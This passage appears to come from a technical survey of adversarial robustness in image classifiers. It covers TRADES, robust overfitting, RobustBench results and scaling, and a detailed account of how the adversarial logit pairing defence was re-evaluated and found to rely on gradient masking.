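Mądry and colleagues trained both networks only against ℓ∞ attacks. They report that the MNIST network still had quite good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at ε = 4.5, where the perturbations could confuse a person. That should have aroused suspicion, because a perturbation of that size can take a typical digit at least halfway to one with a different label. Thresholding also gives dark pixels a gradient of zero, so PGD gets no signal that brightening a few of them a lot could increase the loss. In 2018 Lukas Schott and colleagues used a wider set of attacks and found the network highly susceptible to ℓ2 perturbations.

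Later work has made testing under several norms more routine. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026) describes experiments on ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as well as ℓ∞ attacks, on the grounds that testing under a single norm can hide a model's worst failures.

### A steep fall between two budgets

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives a clear example of robustness that is lost at perturbations slightly larger than the training budget. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the MNIST format, at two perturbation budgets. Training used 20-step PGD and weighted clean and perturbed images equally. The test used 20-step PGD with three restarts on all 10,000 test images.

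| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The model trained at 0.1 loses 65 percentage points of accuracy when the perturbation budget doubles to 0.2. The attack found an adversarial example within 0.2 for more than nine in ten images, so the model is certainly weak at that budget.

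The robustness at 0.1 could be real despite the fall, because training may have pushed most of the distances just past the budget and no further, as Risse and colleagues suspected of their own models. There is no measurement between the two budgets, so we cannot tell whether accuracy drops sharply at exactly 0.1. Durgule concludes that robustness does not transfer across budgets, but this is true only from a smaller budget to a larger one. The model trained at 0.2 also withstands attacks at 0.1, as it must, and is 2.3 points more accurate there than the model trained at 0.1.

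Durgule focuses on the attack's trajectory, the sequence of images that PGD passes through. For each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, he recorded one run at ε = 0.1 and measured the loss at each step, the cosine between successive gradients, and the step at which the prediction first changed. The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their mean gradient cosines at the first step were 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2. Durgule argues that neither the loss nor the gradient cosine tracks robustness, because the two models differ by 60 points at ε = 0.2, and that the step at which the prediction first changes separates them best.

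The argument about the loss is weaker than it looks. He recorded the trajectories at 0.1, where the two models' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses. For the same reason, the step at which images are first misclassified cannot differ much between the models. Of the images each model classifies correctly when clean, about 85% and 89% survive all three restarts.

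The result on gradients is more useful. In single-step training, low alignment accompanied the collapse, though alignment there was measured between the gradients at a clean image and at a random neighbour. Here the model with less aligned gradients is more robust, so low alignment alone does not prove that a model lacks robustness. It may still mean that PGD is less effective at finding adversarial examples for that model and that 68.24% is too high. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, and he tested one small network on one dataset.

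### The cost in clean accuracy, and TRADES

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. The clean accuracy of Mądry's wide network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and Durgule's network lost more clean accuracy at the larger training budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies of 82% to 94% for robust CIFAR-10 models, and finds a substantial penalty even against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. In the CIFAR-10 sample that Risse's group measured, images of different classes were much more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so overlap between classes does not make this loss unavoidable there.

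Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss in 2019 that makes the trade-off adjustable. The error under attack has two parts:

1 − R(ε) = (1 − R(0)) + (R(0) − R(ε)).

The first is the clean error. The second is the share of images that the model gets right until someone attacks them. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p_k(x) · ln(p_k(x) / p_k(x + δ)). It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The true class y appears only in the first term, so the second term penalises changes in the predicted probabilities whether or not the prediction is correct. During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises the divergence.

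The classifier gave the cat picture from the first section probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for cat, dog and truck before the perturbation, and 0.405, 0.495 and 0.100 after it. The clean loss is 0.41 and the divergence is 0.15. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total loss is 1.15, most of it from the divergence term. A larger β makes predictions more stable under perturbation but lowers clean accuracy.

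On the RobustBench leaderboard, the original TRADES model has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack, while Mądry's model with the same architecture has 87.14% and 44.04%. TRADES is about nine points more accurate under attack and only about two points less accurate on clean images, but its new loss function may not account for all of the improvement.

### Robust overfitting

Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported in 2020 that PGD training usually goes on too long. Accuracy under attack on the test images rises at first, peaks soon after the learning rate first drops, and then declines for the rest of the run, while accuracy under attack on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy can also keep improving, so a developer who watches only that will miss the decline.

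The training attack still works, unlike in the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training. The network learns to resist it around the training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images. Researchers have not settled why the effect is so much stronger than in ordinary training.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy under attack on held-out images. Rice's group found that this alone made PGD training about as robust as most later methods, including TRADES. Their leaderboard entry has 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as TRADES, although it uses a larger network. Averaging weights from different points in training also helps.

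A comparison between training methods therefore has to state which weights it used. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a new method beats PGD and TRADES training on the last iterate, the weights at the end of training. Such a lead may reflect less overfitting rather than higher peak robustness. Durgule chose his weights by clean validation accuracy, so his networks may not have been at their most robust either.

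### Current scores and where the gains came from

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 came from Bartoldson's group, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of Mądry's model is 30 points lower. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds to the Bartoldson network an operator that flattens small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have been the record, but an attack that approximated the operator's gradient reduced this to 73.10%. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest known figure. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit such adaptive evaluations so that designers do not tune their defences to AutoAttack.

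Much of the progress came from training data. The following leaderboard entries all use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the rows do not completely isolate the effect of the data. Still, using a hundred times as many synthetic images added about 2 points, and using half that number from a better image generator added almost 5 more. Extra data also raised clean accuracy, so robustness and clean accuracy conflict less on CIFAR-10 than the early results suggested. If robust overfitting comes from seeing the same images too often, it makes sense that a nearly endless supply of new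 ones helps.

Larger networks also reach higher robust accuracy. With the same 100 million synthetic images, a small residual network reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 63.38% and the WideResNet-70-16 66.10%. Changes to the architecture have helped less. With 50 million synthetic images, a redesigned WideResNet-70-16 scored 71.07% and the standard one 70.69%, a difference that could be partly chance. MixedNUTS, an ensemble that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

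On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the best models classify about 60% of images correctly under attack. The top RobustBench score was 59.56% in mid-2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for four strong models on a random sample of 1,000 images. The sampling error is about 1.5 points, so these figures may differ slightly from the leaderboard's.

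| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

All four models were trained on PGD with only three steps. The newer designs do much better than the ResNet, but the two best are more than four times its size. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and the training recipe matters a lot. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein note that researchers had mostly studied adversarial training on small datasets and ResNets, and propose a training scheme that works across newer architectures. An ImageNet baseline from 2018 had a robust accuracy of 3.9%, but this was measured at 16/255,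 so it is of little use for judging progress since then.

### How much further the scores can go

Bartoldson's group trained more than 200 CIFAR-10 models to find out what further scale would buy. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fit predicts a loss under attack of

6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The 0.48 remains whatever one spends, and by their conversion it corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times as many as their record model needed.

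The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training compute. A network with less than a third of its weights, trained on more images with the same compute, beat it by almost a point. The 90% ceiling is much less certain, because it is a long extrapolation from one family of networks on one dataset. A second version of the fit puts the constant at 0.52, which would mean a ceiling of about 87%.

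To check whether a ceiling below 100% was plausible, three members of the group classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. On average, they got about 64% right. If they would have recognised all the other test images, their accuracy on the full attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The group judged that 727 images no longer showed their labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

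This supports the objection Fort made with his two pictures, that some successful attacks change what an image shows. A budget of 8/255 was supposed to prevent that. But the study has only three human judges, all of them authors, and the agreement between the two 90% figures could be a coincidence. Excluding the 727 images also raises the model's robust accuracy only to 79.49%, because the other 1,902 failures are on images that the group still considered recognisable.

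Reznik and colleagues looked for disagreement between models and people on images less like ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four ImageNet models confidently chose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick between the two classes. The models agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants agreed with them about 86% of the time. The models' average had to be around 50% because whenever one model of a pair matched a person, the other did not. People did not consistently side with any one model, which the experiment could have detected.

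Seventeen other RobustBench models, which give a fairer measure because they had no part in making the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model with high robust accuracy at 4/255 gives stable answers for images close to real photographs, but it can still place the boundary between a lion and a golden retriever differently from people.

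## Adversarial logit pairing: the claim and the re-evaluations

By early 2018, PGD training had made networks robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Earlier defences there had about 1% accuracy under white-box multi-step attacks. Kannan and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on PGD images and found that this alone helped little. They then added a penalty called adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, about seven times the accuracy without it. Later that year, Engstrom and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a released ALP network to 0.6%.

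### The pairing penalty

ALP starts from mixed PGD training, which gives clean images and their PGD versions equal weight in the loss, and adds a term that compares the two versions of each image. For a batch of m images, the training loss is

J + λ · (1/m) · the sum over the batch of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖₂²,

where J is the mixed PGD loss, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of xᵢ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the first section's example, a perturbation moved the logits for cat, dog and truck from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.4, 1.6 and 0. The squared distance between the two lists is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.72. With λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 0.36 to the two cross-entropy losses of 0.41 and 0.90.

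Kannan and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training leaves out useful information. It labels both the clean and the attacked picture "cat", but doesn't indicate that the attacked picture is more like its clean original than like pictures of other cats. Pairing the logits adds this information. The researchers expect it to make the network rely more on features that matter, such as the position of a cat's ears, and less on features that a small perturbation can change.

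TRADES, which appeared a year later, also compares predictions on clean and attacked images, but it uses probabilities instead of logits. Adding 5 to every logit of the attacked cat picture leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the ALP distance from 0.72 to 75.7. Kannan's group had also tried a penalty on probabilities, taken from a method for learning from unlabelled images. On MNIST this penalty improved on PGD training, but ALP did consistently better.

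A network can also reduce the ALP penalty without becoming harder to fool. If it divides all its logits by 10, every predicted class stays the same and the distance for the cat picture falls from 0.72 to 0.0072. The cross-entropy terms discourage this, because small logits make predictions less confident, but they don't rule it out.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also paired clean images at random, usually from different classes, to find out how much the choice of pairs mattered. In this variant, called clean logit pairing, the penalty pulls together the logits of, for example, a cat image and a truck image, while cross-entropy pulls them apart. To their surprise, the resulting networks did well under attack on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, so they also penalised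 the size of the logits directly, a method they called logit squeezing.

Neither variant needs adversarial examples during training, so both take little more computation than ordinary training. The best results with clean logit pairing depended on adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Noise alone raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from nearly 0% to about 25%.

### The 2018 results

The MNIST attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from a single random start, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The SVHN attack took 10 steps of 3/255 with a budget of 12/255.

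| Dataset | Training | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixed PGD | 98.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | Mixed PGD with ALP | 98.8% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 99.0% | 86.4% | 96.8% |
| SVHN | Mixed PGD | 96.9% | 44.4% | 55.4% |
| SVHN | Mixed PGD with ALP | 96.2% | 46.9% | 56.2% |
| SVHN | Clean logit pairing | 95.5% | 39.1% | 55.8% |

ALP added 2 or 3 points to white-box accuracy on these datasets and far more on ImageNet. Kannan's group trained Inception v3 for about six days on 53 graphics processors, using targeted attacks in training and testing. At ε = 16/255, white-box accuracy was 0.7% for an undefended network, 1.5% for the single-step training of Kurakin's group, 3.9% for mixed PGD training and 27.9% with ALP. (Engstrom and colleagues attribute the 1.5% to Mądry's method in a table, but the figure for PGD training is 3.9%.)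 With ALP, accuracy on clean images was 72%. A ResNet-101 trained with ALP reached 30.2% under attack. The same architecture reached 1.6% with label smoothing, which trains a network to give less confident answers, and 0.1% with mixup, which trains it on blends of two images.

The ImageNet attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel value by no more than 20/255, while the permitted range is 32/255 wide. If a run starts at a random point and the gradient signs never change, more than a third of the pixel values stop before reaching the edge of that range. If the gradient first leads the attack the wrong way, it has even less chance to recover.

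The published results showed no obvious sign of a problem. Accuracy was lower under white-box attacks (27.9%) than under black-box attacks (46.7%), as expected. But Kannan and colleagues published neither an accuracy-versus-perturbation curve nor a plot of accuracy against the number of attack steps. They did caution that nobody had proved the networks robust and that later attacks might succeed.

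"Adversarial Logit Pairing" also reports an ImageNet test in which adversarial images computed on an ALP network were used against a network with ensemble adversarial training. They lowered that network's accuracy under black-box attack from 66.6% to 47.1%. This result doesn't depend on whether ALP makes a network robust, because adversarial images are valid evidence against any network they fool, whichever network was used to compute them.

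### From 20 steps to 1,000

Engstrom and colleagues began with the evaluation code and trained weights that Kannan's group had released. Accuracy fell sharply when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100. They then wrote their own standard version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At ε = 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly under targeted attacks with random targets and 0.1% under untargeted attacks. The attacks did not require a special loss function or any knowledge of how ALP works.

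Engstrom's group plotted these results for budgets from 0 to 16/255, with an undefended network for comparison. In the targeted plot, the attack's success rate against the ALP network reaches 98.6% at 16/255. In the untargeted plot, the ALP network's accuracy falls to 0.1% at the same budget. The undefended network's accuracy is also roughly 0% there, and the ALP result refutes any claim that the released network is robust at that budget. The two networks could still differ at smaller budgets, but the group states figures only for 16/255, the budget of the original claim.

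Another pair of plots shows how the earlier evaluation could have gone wrong. They show the loss on a single image at each PGD step, with ε fixed and a vertical line at the step where the attack succeeds. The attack took more steps to succeed on the ALP network than on the undefended one, as it generally did for other images. Such a plot shows whether the loss is still changing when the run ends, which an accuracy-versus-perturbation curve can't show. A curve drawn for the ALP network with a 20-step attack would have been too high, but it could still have sloped down smoothly like the curve of a robust network.

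Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss as a surface around individual images. One axis followed the sign of the gradient, and the other followed a random direction in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. The ALP network's surface was sometimes bumpier than the undefended network's, with a lower loss close to the image. An attack that starts in this low region makes little progress in its first steps. This is gradient masking, and it came from the training loss alone, since the network has no unusual components.

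### The unreleased networks

In private correspondence, Kannan's group acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2018 that the group was investigating those networks. The group does not appear to have published the outcome or the networks.

The 27.9% figure comes from an Inception v3, not from the released network. The code that Engstrom's group published, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, uses a ResNet-50 and ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The ALP network in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues is also a ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 72% in the ALP paper.

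The 27.9% and 0.6% accuracies were measured on different networks, so the true robust accuracy of the Inception v3 remains unknown. There is still little reason to believe the 27.9%, because it comes from an attack with at most 10 steps, and 20 steps were too few to expose the weakness of another network trained by the same group with the same method. Checking the figure would require the network's weights and a longer attack.

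The 3.9% for mixed PGD training also doesn't show how well PGD training can work on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues compared eight ImageNet models under white-box attacks, and the most robust was a ResNet-152 trained on PGD images at the same budget of 16/255, with extra layers that smooth its internal features.

### Grid search and 10,000 restarts

The first re-evaluation tested only one network and left out the two variants that need less computation. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with all three methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. They searched for an effective step size and number of steps for the attack, then repeated it from many random starting points.

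The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual value for CIFAR-10. The default attack in the table makes one run, with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack makes 10,000 runs of 200 steps on MNIST (step size 50/255) and 100 runs of 400 steps on CIFAR-10 (step size 4/255). All the attacks are untargeted.

| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
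|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Mixed PGD | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Mixed PGD with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| PGD images only | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| PGD images only, with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |
| Clean images with ALP | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |

(In the last row, cross-entropy applies only to clean images, and attacked images enter the loss only through the pairing penalty.)

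The two low-compute methods lose nearly all their apparent robustness. For logit squeezing on MNIST, better step settings alone lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts caused the rest of the drop. The larger step is almost two thirds of the perturbation budget, so it can move an image past small bumps in the loss where an attack with a step of 0.01 would get stuck.

To show why so many restarts were necessary, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual digits and marked a loss of 2.30, or −ln 0.1, in each plot. Above this value, the true class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the nine other classes must have a higher probability and the digit is misclassified. For some digits, only a few starting points led to such a loss, so a handful of runs would probably have missed the error. The 10,000 runs took 2 million gradient computations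 per image.

ALP improved mixed PGD training by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, more than chance is likely to explain in a sample of 1,000 images. The 1.7-point gain on MNIST could well be chance. In networks trained only on PGD images, ALP slightly lowered accuracy under the strongest attack on both datasets.

### The released Tiny ImageNet network

For Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a network that Kannan's group had released. That network started from weights trained on the full ImageNet, while the others in the table started from scratch. All of them were trained with attacks that targeted the least likely class. The budget is 16/255, and the test attacks target random classes, with the same two settings as on CIFAR-10.

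| Training | Clean | Default | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released ALP network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Clean images with ALP | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Mixed PGD | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Mixed PGD with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| PGD images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| PGD images only, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released network scores more than 6 points higher than PGD training under the default attack, but almost 13 points lower under the strongest attack. A comparison at one perturbation budget can therefore rank defences in the wrong order when the attack's search is too short, even if every defence faces the same attack.

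ALP raised accuracy under attack by 4 points here when added to mixed PGD training. Added to training on PGD images alone, it raised that accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues don't claim that the gains, even the larger ones, are real robustness. The pairing penalty can distort the loss surface, so part of the gain may come from adversarial examples that their attack missed.

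### Why the two re-evaluations differ

The figures of 0.6% and 3.6% are for different released networks, one for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and the other for Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues give this as the reason for the difference. The first network also has five times as many classes. One study's attack used up to 1,000 steps and the other's used 100 runs of 400 steps, but both left very little accuracy.

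The two studies also reach different conclusions about ALP as a method. Engstrom and colleagues tested one network, which had learned to classify from clean images and saw attacked images only through the pairing penalty. Kannan's group mainly recommended combining ALP with mixed PGD training, and this combination kept a small advantage in several of Mosbach's experiments. ALP with clean-image training gave almost no protection on either version of ImageNet, while ALP with mixed PGD training seems at best a modest improvement on PGD training. Both results fall far short of the sevenfold gain originally claimed.

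### Objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues also raised two objections to how ALP departs from Mądry's min-max objective, which minimises the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. Mosbach's results allow a partial check of both.

The first is that ALP also minimises the loss on clean images, whereas in Mądry's objective the network learns only from attacked ones. The evidence that this caused ALP's failure is mixed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned to classify from clean images with ALP were at least as robust as those trained on PGD images. TRADES also applies cross-entropy only to clean images, and it produces robust networks. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the same kind of ALP training left 0.8% accuracy, and adding a cross-entropy term for attacked images raised this to 13.5%. Including clean images in the loss therefore does not prevent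 robustness, but on harder data the pairing penalty seems too weak to produce it without cross-entropy on attacked images.

The second objection is that Kannan's group trained with targeted attacks, whereas Mądry's objective requires attacks that maximize the loss for the correct class. Results from Mosbach and colleagues support this objection. They repeated their Tiny ImageNet training with untargeted attacks and tested the networks against random targets as before. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 9.4% to 17.9% for mixed PGD training, and from 13.5% to 20.1% for mixed PGD training with ALP.

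Training on untargeted PGD images alone was an exception, giving 12.5%, compared with 16.3% for targeted ones. The network trained on untargeted images had a clean accuracy of only 19.6%, so it had barely learned the task. Perhaps the untargeted attack was too hard for it without any clean images to learn from.

The highest accuracy under the strongest random-target attack in all of Mosbach's Tiny ImageNet experiments was 20.1%, from a network trained with ALP. But that network's accuracy on clean images was 37.4%, compared with 54.7% for the same training without ALP. The gain of about 2 points under attack is too small to make up for the loss of 17 points on clean images.

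### A cheaper way to break logit squeezing

Two million gradient computations per image are too many for routine testing. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced the gradient-free attack that is now part of AutoAttack and tested it on the networks Mosbach's group had released. The attack makes random changes, each covering a square patch of the image. Squares suit convolutional networks because the networks' filters also respond to small square regions. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains more complete filter windows than any other shape, so it can have a larger effect on the first layer.

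A single run of Square Attack, using at most 20,000 queries, lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing on MNIST to 2.6%, below the 5.0% that PGD reached with a hundred times as many steps. For clean logit pairing on MNIST, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 6.1%, close to PGD's 4.1%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing to 7.2%, while PGD with restarts lowered it to 1.7%. Neither attack was stronger in every case, but either would have shown that the original MNIST figures were far too high.

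Not every gradient-free attack does this. Mosbach and colleagues had also tried SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the network's outputs for many slightly altered images, but it left logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy on MNIST. A bumpy loss surface causes the same problem for an estimated gradient as for an exact one, whereas Square Attack makes large changes and doesn't use the local slope.

### How much of ALP is logit squeezing

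Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, asked whether ALP helps because it makes two predictions similar or because it keeps the logits small. Write a for the clean logits and b for the attacked ones. The penalty then expands to

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a₁b₁ + … + a_K b_K).

The first two terms apply logit squeezing to the clean and the attacked image. Only the last term rewards agreement between their logits. For the cat picture, the three terms are 5, 4.52 and −8.8, which add up to 0.72.

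Their CIFAR-10 experiments agree with this reading. ALP reduced the variance of the logits on clean images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to PGD training produced slightly more than half of ALP's improvement. Adding it to ALP made the network less robust, presumably because the logits were already small. So a large part of ALP's effect seems to come from the same mechanism that had failed as a defence on its own. This is a good reason to use long attacks when testing networks that combine ALP with PGD training, though it doesn't prove that ALP's effect on them is false.

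Summers and Dinneen did so at ε = 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. They included label smoothing without adversarial training, and their own method, which combines PGD training with label smoothing, a form of mixup, and separate terms that encourage similar logits and small logits.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
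| PGD | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| PGD with ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Their combination | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Label smoothing fails in the same way as the released ALP networks. Its accuracy was 54.7% under FGSM, the highest in the comparison, and 49.4% under five PGD steps. More steps removed nearly all of that accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 20 steps reduced it to 0.2%.

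The networks trained on PGD images are much more robust, and ALP keeps a 3-point lead after 1,000 steps of PGD. Under SPSA the lead shrinks to 0.7 points, well within the sampling error for the 1,000 images in that test. SPSA also found more errors than 1,000-step PGD on the ALP network and on the combination, which Summers and Dinneen take as a sign that both networks mask their gradients to some extent. They do not report runs with many restarts, which mattered most in Mosbach's MNIST tests. ALP's advantage on CIFAR-10 is therefore small and not fully established.

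### Label smoothing as a replacement for adversarial training

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that either method, combined with Gaussian noise on the training images, could match or beat adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their networks had about 50% accuracy under white-box iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

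Shafahi and colleagues start from the formula for the budget an attacker needs against a linear classifier, which is the gap between two logits divided by the ℓ1 norm of the difference between their gradients. They measured both quantities on MNIST networks and found that adversarial training shrinks the gap, which by itself would reduce robustness. But the gradient difference shrinks even more, so the ratio rises. They then asked whether forcing the gap to shrink would make the gradient difference shrink too.

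Label smoothing shrinks the logit gap because the network can match the smoothed targets with small logits. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.75, the target probability is 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the others. A logit gap of ln 3, about 1.1, produces exactly these probabilities. Summers and Dinneen found that the logits of such a network span a range of about 1.2, compared with 20 without smoothing.

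Shrinking the logit gap doesn't improve robustness if the gradients shrink in the same proportion. Dividing every logit by 10, for example, divides both the gap and the gradients by 10, so the required budget stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues found that the methods can even reduce robustness when used alone. An MNIST network trained with logit squeezing had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD without noise and 76% with it. They attribute the improvement to gradients that become smaller or point in more similar directions when training includes noisy images.

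The formula assumes that the loss surface is nearly flat, as in a linear model, but Mosbach's group had found the opposite in networks trained in this way. One of the MNIST networks in Shafahi's paper kept 72.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD. It used a squeezing weight of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same values Mosbach and colleagues had used a year earlier. Their network kept 70.6% under 40-step PGD, but only 5.0% when the attack used larger steps and restarts. The two networks differ in their penalties and training lengths, but Shafahi's would very probably have shown a similar drop under the stronger attack.

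The CIFAR-10 claim is harder to judge because there seems to be no independent attack on those networks. In the closest comparisons, accuracy fell to 1.7% for logit squeezing with noise in Mosbach's tests, though at twice the budget, and to 7.2% for label smoothing at nearly the same budget, though without noise. Until someone attacks the CIFAR-10 networks with many steps and restarts, their 50% accuracy should not count as evidence that small logits can replace adversarial training.

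### Steadier under ordinary disturbances

ALP may still help with image changes that no attacker chooses. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) tested networks on pictures that change gradually through noise, blur, weather effects and digital alterations. One was a publicly available Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ALP. By the benchmark's measures, its top prediction flipped 41% less often than a standard network's, and its top five predictions shifted 40% less.

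This network appears to be the one whose accuracy Mosbach's group reduced to 3.6%. The two results are compatible, because random disturbances rarely cause the errors that a deliberate search finds.
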